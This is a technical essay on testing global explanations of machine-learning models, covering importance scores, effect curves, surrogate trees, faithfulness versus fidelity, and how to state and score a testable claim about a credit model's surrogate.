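# Testing global explanations of machine-learning models across datasets and settings

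## What global explanations are and how they are made

A global explanation of a machine-learning model is a short summary of how the model behaves over all its inputs. It can be a ranking of the input features, a set of curves, or a small decision tree that imitates the model. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks often predict better than a simple formula, but they compute each prediction from thousands of numbers or more, and nobody can see what drives the output by reading those numbers. So a bank that scores loans with such a model, or a regulator who inspects the bank, has to work from a summary, which always leaves things out and may also be wrong about the model.

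A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) distinguishes global importance scores, which cover a feature's effect over the entire input space, from local scores, which cover its effect at a single point. Global and local explanations can differ and both be correct. For example, a feature that decides a handful of cases and has no effect on the rest will rank high in those cases and low overall.

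A linear regression with a few terms, a short decision tree or a brief list of rules needs no separate explanation, because the reader can look at the model itself. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, call linear regression fully interpretable through its coefficients, but add that such simple models rarely match the process that generated the data. The methods below explain a model after it has been trained. Most of them treat the model as a black box, written $f$, and require only that the analyst can feed it inputs and see its predictions.

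### A toy model

Suppose a black box predicts house prices from floor area ($x_1$), a location score ($x_2$) and the number of rooms ($x_3$). Each feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Location is independent of the other two, while area and rooms have a correlation of 0.9. The formula inside the box is

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2,$$

so the model ignores the number of rooms. Actual prices equal $f(x)$ plus random noise with variance 1, which means that no model could do better than this one and that its average squared error is 1. The toy is itself readable by design, of course. That is what makes it useful here, since anyone can check by hand what each method returns.

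### Importance scores

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, takes one column of the data and shuffles it, so that each house gets some other house's floor area. The analyst then measures how much worse the predictions become. In the notation of Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, with $L$ for the loss (here squared error), $Y$ for the true outcome, $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ for all the others,

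$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. In the toy example, the scores are 8 for area, 2 for location and 0 for rooms. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer the ratio of the loss after scrambling to the loss before, which they call model reliance. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. The toy example's ratios, in the same order, are 9, 3 and 1. Either measure is usually shown as a bar chart, from which a user would infer that this model relies heavily on area, less on location and not at all on rooms.

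Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) removes the column altogether and trains a new model without it:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the refitted model. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), which proposed the method, uses absolute rather than squared error, but the idea is the same. Without floor area, the best refit of the toy is $1.8x_3 + x_2$, since rooms can stand in for most of what area told the model. The error rises by only $4(1-0.9^2) = 0.76$. Dropping location costs 1 and dropping rooms costs nothing. So the ranking has flipped, and location now comes first. A user may infer from LOCO what it would cost to stop collecting a feature. That is a fact about the training procedure and the data as much as about $f$, because $f_{-j}$ is a different model.

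SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, sits between the two. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, start by defining what $f$ can do when it has only a subset $S$ of the features. They average its predictions over the missing ones, given the known ones, which yields a restricted model $f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The predictive power of the subset is the drop in loss compared with always predicting the mean:

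$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\big].$$

A feature's SAGE value is the power it adds when it joins a subset, averaged over subsets with the weights that the Shapley value from game theory prescribes. For $d$ features,

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni j} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This amounts to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. In the toy example, floor area adds 4 if it is added before rooms and 0.76 if it is added after, so its value is 2.38. Rooms add 3.24 if they are added before floor area and nothing if they are added after, so their value is 1.62. Location adds 1 in any order. The three values sum to 5, the model's total predictive power, and a user would read them as shares of it.

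Rooms now outrank location, although $f$ contains no term for rooms. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that features the model never uses can receive credit, and say this may sometimes be desirable. Reyero Lobo and colleagues think this behavior makes the score unsuitable for scientific discovery. They require at minimum that a feature score zero exactly when it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the others carry, and conditional SAGE fails this requirement. They grant that how far to discount overlapping features depends on the purpose (they also use rooms and surface area in house prices as an example). Dropping features with low scores is also risky. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples in which the Shapley axioms alone do not guarantee a good subset of features.

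SAGE software often fills in missing features with values drawn at random from the whole dataset, without regard to the known ones, because this is far easier than sampling from the right conditional distribution. Covert and colleagues note that this shortcut makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less. In the toy example, it gives scores of 4, 1 and 0.

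| Method, applied to the toy model | Floor area | Location | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 2.38 | 1 | 1.62 |
| SAGE, marginal shortcut | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal (described below) | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0 |

None of these rows contains a calculation error. They are right answers to different questions about the same two-term formula.

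### Effect curves

An importance score gives no direction: it does not tell a user whether a larger floor area raises the price or lowers it. An effect curve does. The oldest common kind is the partial dependence plot (PDP), from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*. To find its height at a value $x$, the analyst sets feature $j$ to $x$ in every row of the data, leaves the other columns alone, and averages the predictions:

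$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(x, x_{i,-j}).$$

For the toy model, this produces a straight line of slope 2 for area, a line of slope 1 for location and a flat line for rooms. A user would infer that one more standard deviation of floor area adds 2 to the predicted price, whatever the rest of the house is like. Ignoring the rest of the house is safe only for some models. According to *Greedy Function Approximation*, the curve completely describes how predictions vary with a feature when that feature's contribution adds to the rest of the model or multiplies it, and less completely the further the model departs from those forms. Even in the multiplicative case, the curve can mislead. If $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ averages zero, the PDP of $x_1$ is flat, because rising lines for some rows cancel falling lines for others. Plotting one line per row (individual conditional expectation,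 or ICE, curves) shows the cancellation.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots replace the long sweep with many short steps. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, cuts the range of feature $j$ into $K$ intervals with edges $z_0, \dots, z_K$. For each row whose value falls in interval $k$, the method moves that value to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and records the difference in prediction. It averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from the left:

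$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_{ij} \in (z_{k-1}, z_k]} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big] - \text{constant}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and the constant centers the curve on zero. In the toy example, each difference for area is $2(z_k - z_{k-1})$ because the location term cancels, so the sum is again a line of slope 2. ALE also requires less computation, since a PDP with 50 grid points needs 25 times as many model evaluations.

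A simpler plot would average the predictions for houses near a given value of the feature, without taking differences. In the toy example, that plot slopes upward by 1.8 for rooms because houses with many rooms tend to be large. ALE avoids this by taking differences and, like the PDP, gives rooms a flat line.

The PDP and ALE curves differ when correlated features interact. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, Apley derives a flat PDP but a parabolic ALE curve, $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. He does not claim that either is the true main effect. He advises looking at the interaction before interpreting single-feature curves. This seems right, but a user who receives only the curves cannot do it.

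### Surrogate trees and rules

*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes a surrogate as an interpretable prediction model that approximates a complex one. The analyst collects inputs, asks the black box for its predictions, and fits the small model to those predictions instead of the real outcomes:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ might be all linear formulas, or all trees with at most four leaves. The black box will label as many inputs as anyone cares to generate. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this to grow a tree by querying a neural network, and Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, sample new points actively so that the tree does not overfit.

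A tree is a flowchart, and the simplest way to get a rule set from it is to write each path from root to leaf as an if-then statement. A four-leaf tree grown on the toy example in the usual greedy way, one best split at a time, splits on floor area at about −0.98, 0 and 0.98. One of its rules is "if floor area is more than 0.98 standard deviations above average, predict a price 3.0 above average". The tree reproduces 71% of the variance in the black box's predictions but never uses location. A user who relied on it alone would conclude that location is irrelevant, although a fifth of the variance in $f$ comes from it. Trees with quite different structures can also approximate the same black box, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) points out, so the particular splits deserve less trust than they usually get.

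### Averages of local explanations

A global explanation can also come from many local ones. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) splits a single prediction among the features. It uses the same Shapley formula as SAGE, but $v(S)$ is now the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and the calculation doesn't use the true outcome. For a linear model, if the marginal shortcut is used to fill in missing features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its difference from the average. A house 1.5 standard deviations larger than average gets a SHAP value of $+3$ for area.

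These SHAP values average to zero over all houses, so the usual global summary is the mean of their absolute values: 1.60 for area, 0.80 for location and 0 for rooms. By this measure, area is twice as important as location, whereas by permutation importance it was four times as important. The ratios differ because mean absolute SHAP measures changes in the prediction, while permutation importance and SAGE measure changes in the loss, as Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) point out in *xplainfi*. Covert and colleagues show that computing SHAP values for the loss on each row and averaging them gives exactly SAGE.

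LIME, another local method, fits a small linear model to the black box's behavior near one case. Its global version, SP-LIME, chooses a set of representative cases and combines their explanations, according to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020). The user gets a handful of local formulas and has to trust that the chosen cases represent the others.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

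Suppose an analyst's table lacks floor area, so the analyst explains the toy model with the surrogate $g(x) = 1.8x_3 + x_2$. In words, the explanation is that the model predicts higher prices for houses with more rooms and better locations.

Fidelity is the measured agreement between the black box's predictions and those an explanation implies, on a stated set of inputs. Here it is fairly high, since $g$ reproduces 85% of the variance in $f$, though what counts as high depends on what a trivial surrogate would score. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to people, and this one would look reasonable to an estate agent. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation is true of the model. This explanation is unfaithful because $f$ does not use the number of rooms. If new partition walls raise the room count by one unit without changing the floor area, $g$ rises by 1.8 and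 $f$ stays the same.

The four-leaf tree has lower fidelity than $g$, 71% against 85%, yet it is hard to call it less faithful, because it omits location but adds nothing false. The statement "the number of rooms makes no difference to this model" is perfectly faithful, though many home buyers would find it implausible. A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the world, because an explanation of a bad model describes the model's mistakes.

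### Why correlated features cause trouble

Shuffling floor area while leaving the room count in place creates huge houses with one room and tiny ones with eight, and the black box must make predictions for them although it saw nothing like them in training. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status, where permutation evaluates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children. The toy model still gives sensible predictions for such combinations because its formula is linear. A random forest predicts an average over the training houses that share the impossible house's leaves, which may not resemble it in either area or rooms, so the score reflects behavior that the data did not constrain. Partial dependence, marginal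 SAGE and marginal SHAP all evaluate the model on such combinations, as does a surrogate if its generated inputs ignore the correlation between features.

Staying close to the real data also has drawbacks. If the analyst redraws floor area only from houses with the same number of rooms, its permutation score falls from 8 to 1.52, below location's score of 2. Conditional SAGE also avoids impossible houses, but it credits a feature the model does not use. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* says that the marginal and conditional versions of importance often differ drastically when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings. ALE plots do best, but sources disagree about whether they extrapolate. Apley holds that they do not need to. Borgonovo and colleagues list them among the methods that suffer from extrapolation, but also observe that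 ALE's query points always lie close to real ones. Each query point is at most one interval's width from a real point, so the risk is small with narrow intervals and grows with wider ones.

Ewald and colleagues construct an extreme case. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, let both be standard normal and unrelated to the outcome, and let $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. This model outputs 0 on every input that can occur, yet its permutation importance for $x_1$ is 2. The score correctly reflects that changing $x_1$ alone changes the output of $f$, but it misdescribes what the model does with the inputs it will actually receive. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the score was presented as describing the function or its behavior on those inputs.

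## Stating what the explanation claims

In the last example, a permutation importance of 2 correctly described the function but not its behavior on real inputs. We can't test the number alone, so we first have to turn the explanation into a statement that could be false. That requires deciding whether the statement is about the trained model or the process that produced the data, which inputs it covers, which output it is about, and how large an error would refute it.

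### The model or the process behind the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that what an explanation should describe depends on its use. They compared Shapley values computed with the marginal shortcut to conditional Shapley values. In their first case, a bank has refused a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should describe the bank's own model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gives credit to features that the model does not use, and changing those does not affect the prediction.

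In their second case, a biologist uses a model only as a tool to find the genes that determine the response to a drug. The team took real gene data from leukemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that keeps few features. This time the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because a lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others.

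Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets of explanation: one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the process that generated the data. In one of their simulations, the outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. A random forest trained on these data gets permutation importances of 6.67 for $x_1$, 1.82 for $x_3$ and 0.15 for $x_2$. The forest has learned to use $x_2$ slightly as a stand-in for $x_1$, so the 0.15 is correct for the forest but false as a statement about the process. Testing a claim about the fitted model requires only the model and some inputs. To test a claim about the algorithm, the analyst must retrain on resampled data, and to test one about the process, the analyst must also argue that the model comes close to the best possible predictor.

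Sometimes the analyst cannot choose what the explanation claims. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates importance from the data and a record of predictions, without querying the model, and acknowledges that its explanations can only be true to the data. Even a claim about the process is not a claim about causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state.

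With surrogates this choice is easy to overlook, because a surrogate makes predictions of its own and invites people to judge it by them. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network on each of three datasets, fitted a linear surrogate $g$ to the network's predictions, and fitted a second linear model directly to the real outcomes. Eshbaugh's "linearity score" is the surrogate's fidelity, expressed as $R^2$, the share of variance reproduced:

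$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}.$$

On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and the network predicted the real costs with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The surrogate's $R^2$ on the real costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to them. The claim that the surrogate's formula describes the network was therefore fairly good, but the claim that it describes what drives insurance costs had less support than the same claim about the linear model.

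The size of that gap is odd. If the network predicted the average cost for every kind of customer exactly, the linear formula closest to the network would also be the one closest to the real costs, and both linear models would score about $0.92 \times 0.87 = 0.80$. The fall to 0.67 has to come from errors in the network that the surrogate copied. But if all four figures described the same large sample, they would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems too high for predicting medical bills. The study is also small, with one author, three datasets and one small network design for each, and the insurance figures have no error bars. I would not rely on the exact gap, but the distinction does not depend on it.

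The synthetic dataset was a sanity check. Its outcome is $x \sin x$ plus noise for $x$ between −4 and 4. This curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line is flat. The network scored 0.98, and both linear models scored about zero. Fidelity was also about zero, correctly showing that no linear formula describes this network.

### Which inputs, which output, how much error

Eshbaugh's third dataset, on California house values, shows why a claim has to specify the inputs it covers. Eshbaugh trained the network only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then measured fidelity there and in the lowest and highest tenths by income, along with each model's root mean square error on the real values.

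| Income group | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

A claim of 0.65 fidelity that didn't specify which inputs it covered would be badly wrong for the poorest areas. In the richest areas fidelity held up, but the surrogate now predicted house values better than the network did. The surrogate didn't match the network more closely than before; the network had become less accurate at predicting house values, which fidelity doesn't measure.

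Eshbaugh takes the drop in $R^2$ at the low end as a sign that the network is strongly nonlinear there. But $R^2$ measures the surrogate's squared error relative to the variance of the network's predictions, so it could also drop because those predictions vary less among the poorest areas, even if the surrogate's errors are no larger. It is therefore safer to state the tolerance in the units of the prediction as well.

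Whether an explanation is true can depend on which model output it describes. A credit model can output a probability of default, the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default), or a decision to approve or decline. A feature that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a 5% risk to about 13% and a 50% risk to about 73%. The claim that this feature has the same effect on everyone is therefore true of the log-odds but false of the probability. Ewald and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one feature sets the average of the outcome and another sets only its spread. The best predictor under squared error ignores the second feature, so every method that perturbs features gives it a score of zero, even though it affects the risk of an extreme result.

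### How faithfulness criteria differ

Even with the target fixed as the model, criteria for faithfulness can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write many of them in a common form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big].$$

Here $e$ is an explanation of the model's score $s$ for one case $x$, and $\nu$ is a distribution over altered versions of that case, such as the same loan application with one debt removed. The rule $\ell$ grades how the model responds to each alteration, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades, usually by averaging. The account covers only explanations of single cases, but surrogate fidelity has similar parts: a population of inputs, the squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's predictions at each input,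 and a mean.

They prove with a small example that three common criteria can each prefer a different explanation. A model has four on-off features and scores 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature at a time costs 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. Three explanations assign importance values to the four features, in order:

| Importance values | Squared error in predicting those four drops (lower is better) | Points lost if only the top two features stay on (lower is better) | Points lost if the top two are switched off (higher is better) |
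|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes out best once, and the example contains no noise. Four importance values can mean "these are the drops you would see", "these two features are enough" or "the score depends on these two". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, accuracy about the model, but that it is incomplete until someone specifies the explanation's claim. That claim has to come from the explanation's intended use.

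Their case study is the adverse action notice, in which a US creditor that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the law, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notice must therefore describe the creditor's model, and a true statement about why people default would not meet the requirement. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors, takes the difference in log-odds between the applicant and an approved reference profile, divides that difference among the factors with the Shapley formula, and names the factors with the largest shares.

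Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of this procedure the setting justifies. They find good reasons to use a reference profile close to the approval line. The notice explains why the applicant was refused instead of approved, one of the regulation's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the notice should teach people where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the 75th percentile, in the favorable direction, of every predictor.

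Choosing which reasons to list is harder when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high card utilization together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency independently adds 3, and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula assigns 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would remove all 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so the notice names neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave this open, and I think they are right to, since the regulation does not specify how to divide a joint effect.

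### Why two methods can disagree and both be right

Global importance methods also differ in how they treat interactions. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement between methods on one model to this and to how they treat dependence between features. Their toy model is

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each $-1$ or $1$ with equal chance, $x_1$ follows a standard bell curve, and $x_4$ scatters around the value of $x_3$. As with the product $x_1x_2$ earlier, the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is flat. A method that compares the full prediction with the prediction without $x_1$ returns $3x_1x_2$. For $x_4$, a marginal method returns $2x_4$. A conditional method adds what $x_4$ reveals about $x_3$, which works out as $\tanh(x_4)$, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. All four answers are correct.

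The paper proposes GRANITE, a method that looks for regions where two chosen explanation methods agree. It grows a small decision tree, picking the splits that most reduce the disagreement. In the toy model, a single split on $x_2$ makes both methods return $3x_1$ on one side and $-3x_1$ on the other. On a gradient-boosted model of hourly bike rentals, one split cut the gap between partial dependence and the individual curves to 30% of its original size on test data, and three levels of splits cut it to 4%. The gap between ordinary and conditional permutation importance fell to 26% and 3%. A neural network and a random forest gave similar results. The splits are also easy to interpret, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and a single curve for the hour blurs these two patterns.

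Explaining each region separately works best where effects change abruptly, as between working days and weekends. Smooth changes may need many regions. Agreement between methods is not a test of faithfulness, because Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as coming only from interactions and dependence, not from estimation errors. Their result can still help in writing clearer claims. For example, "On working days, predicted rentals peak at rush hour" is much less ambiguous than "hour is the most important feature".

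Reyero Lobo and colleagues start from the other end. They want the analyst to define the quantity of interest first, then choose a way to estimate it, and then attach statistical guarantees. Seen this way, some methods that look like rivals turn out to have the same target. Let $m$ be the best possible predictor under squared error, $m_{-j}$ the best one without feature $j$, and $\tilde X_j$ a value of the feature redrawn to fit the other features. Then

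$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m(X))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m(X))^2\big]\Big).$$

The left side is LOCO and the right side is half the conditional permutation importance. In the house-price model, the LOCO score for floor area was 0.76, which is half its conditional permutation score of 1.52. Ordinary permutation importance, which was 8, estimates a different quantity.

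If LOCO and half the conditional permutation score differ widely, the model is far from the best predictor or one of the estimates is poor. LOCO and ordinary permutation importance can differ even when nothing is wrong, because they have different targets. In simulations with ten correlated features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that methods with the same target gave similar scores whether they retrained the model or perturbed its inputs.

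Reyero Lobo and colleagues also dispute a warning from Ewald and colleagues that permutation importance can flag features unrelated to the outcome. They prove, under standard assumptions, that permutation importance is zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to the others. The proof concerns the best possible predictor and rules out features that are exact functions of others, whereas Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model to 7,000 rows in which $x_1$ and its near-copy $x_2$ had nothing to do with the outcome. The fitted model contained the stray term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, a milder case of their $x_1 - x_2$ model, so permutation importance flagged both features. In Reyero Lobo and colleagues' experiments with gradient boosting, random forests and neural networks, irrelevant features scored about zero. The warning still applies to an analyst with one fitted model and near-duplicate columns.

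### A claim statement for a credit model

Suppose a lender scores personal loan applications with a boosted-tree model, and its risk team has built an eight-leaf surrogate tree to show managers how the model behaves. The lender and all the numbers here are invented.

| Choice | What the risk team writes |
|---|---|
| Model | The version in use on September 1, 2026, without later updates |
| Explanation | The eight-leaf tree, with one predicted log-odds of default per leaf |
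| Target | The model. The claim does not cover who actually defaults, or what would happen if an applicant paid off a card |
| Inputs | Applications for up to $20,000 received from September to November 2026; a random 10,000, none of which the team used to grow the tree |
| Output | The log-odds of default, and the decision at the lender's current cutoff |
| Comparison | The model's output and the tree's output for the same application |
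| Tolerance | A gap of at most 0.5 in log-odds for at least 90% of applications; the same decision for at least 95% of those the model approves and at least 95% of those it declines |

A gap of 0.5 means that where the model predicts a 10% risk of default, the tree may predict anything from about 6% to 15%. Managers who find that too loose should object before the test. The team sets separate tolerances for approvals and refusals because, if the model refuses few applicants, a tree that approved everyone would agree with it most of the time. The claim is false if the gap exceeds 0.5 for more than 1,000 of the 10,000 applications, or if the tree reverses more than one in twenty of the model's approvals or more than one in twenty of its refusals.

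## Scoring a surrogate against the black box

The lender's risk team now has a testable claim about its eight-leaf tree. The team grew the tree on the black box's outputs for one batch of loan applications. To test the claim, it runs a second batch through both models and measures how closely they agree.

The second batch has to be new, because a large enough tree can memorize the first. It should also consist of real applications from the population named in the claim, even if the team grew the tree partly on synthetic ones. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to records from a US census dataset. About 73% of the resulting synthetic records broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain, and noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Agreement on such records is weak evidence that the tree matches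 the black box on real applicants.

### Agreement, R² and skill

If the black box $f$ and the surrogate $g$ both output a label, such as "approve", the usual score is the share of the $n$ test inputs on which the labels match:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)].$$

If the models output numbers, the usual score is $R^2$, which Eshbaugh used. It is one minus the surrogate's average squared error divided by the variance of the black box's predictions.

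Label agreement can be high for a surrogate that describes nothing. Suppose a model says yes in 90% of cases. The surrogate "always yes" then has 90% fidelity. A tree that agrees with the model in 94% of cases sounds excellent, but it is only four points better than a two-word sentence. A skill score makes this visible by comparing the surrogate with a reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}.$$

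Burger defines $D$ as the average squared difference between two models' probabilities, but the formula works equally well with the share of labels that differ. "Always yes" disagrees with the model in 10% of cases and the tree disagrees with it in 6%, so the tree's skill is $1 - 0.06/0.10 = 0.4$. A skill of 1 means exact agreement, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the reference was better. $R^2$ is a skill score whose reference is the average prediction.

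A skill of 0.4 does not show where the errors fall. The tree disagrees with the model on 600 of 10,000 applications. If 500 of those are among the 1,000 refusals, the tree disagrees with the model on half the refusals but only about 1% of the approvals. The lender's claim required 95% agreement on approvals and on refusals separately, which is impossible for a tree with 94% agreement overall.

Labels also lose information, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". If the black box provides probabilities or log-odds, it's better to compare those and report the typical gap in the same units beside $R^2$. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) did both for 32 models that predict death or dependency. For each one, a language model that could only query the black box wrote one surrogate, in a median of 16 minutes, and an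 analyst wrote another. The language model's surrogates were off by 0.126 in log-odds on average and the analyst's by 0.186. The language model did worst on neural networks, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.923 and a mean gap of 0.269. A gap of that size would turn a predicted risk of 10% into nearly 13%, and a clinician can judge that change more easily than an $R^2$.

An average score can also hide a region where the surrogate fits poorly. Burger trained a small neural network on two interlocking crescents of points and fitted a simple local surrogate around each of 50 points on the network's decision boundary. Relative to a constant prediction, the surrogates' average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighborhood but 0.258 close to the point each was meant to explain. Few test inputs lay that close, so the errors there barely affected the overall score. The same can happen with a global surrogate,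 because its overall squared error is the average of the regional errors, weighted by the number of test inputs in each region.

### Trees extracted from neural networks

Researchers have measured fidelity on test data since at least the mid-1990s. In 1995, Andrews and colleagues made it one of four criteria for judging rules extracted from trained models, according to *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*. Craven and Shavlik reported it for TREPAN, their program that grows a decision tree by querying a neural network.

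An ordinary tree learner has fewer and fewer examples to work with as it moves down the tree. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 for every split, and makes up any shortfall with synthetic examples that satisfy all the splits above. It expands first the leaf with the largest value of

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity}),$$

which is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. Growth stops at 15 splits or earlier.

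The extracted trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test examples, which Craven and Shavlik call close approximations. They give no fidelity for a tree that never saw the network, but their accuracy figures set limits on it. On the congressional voting data, the network was wrong in 7.8% of cases, and a tree that the standard C4.5 program fitted to the real outcomes was wrong in 10.8%. The two disagreed most if their errors never coincided (18.6%) and least if the tree repeated all of the network's errors (3.0%). The same calculation for all four datasets gives these ranges:

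| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Possible agreement between C4.5 tree and network | TREPAN's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 55.5–86.5% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 75.0–93.8% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 84.4–96.2% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 81.4–97.0% | 95.9% |

The heart data is the only case where it is certain that querying the network produced a closer imitation than ignoring it would have. On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree matched the real labels more often (87.6%) than it matched the network. Two accurate models of the same data agree on most cases anyway, so a tree fitted directly to the outcomes is a much more demanding baseline than "always yes", and adding one takes almost no extra work. The case for TREPAN's trees is stronger on size. Its tree for the protein data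 had 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5's, and was slightly more accurate.

### Trees with a formula in each leaf

A model-based tree puts a small linear formula in each leaf instead of a single number. Ideally, the splits capture the interactions between features, leaving only additive effects in each leaf. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that grow such trees. SLIM tries every split on every feature and keeps the one that most reduces the squared error. GUIDE, MOB and CTree first use a statistical test to choose a feature, then choose a split point. GUIDE tests for patterns in the signs of the errors, while MOB and CTree test whether the formula's coefficients vary with a feature's value.

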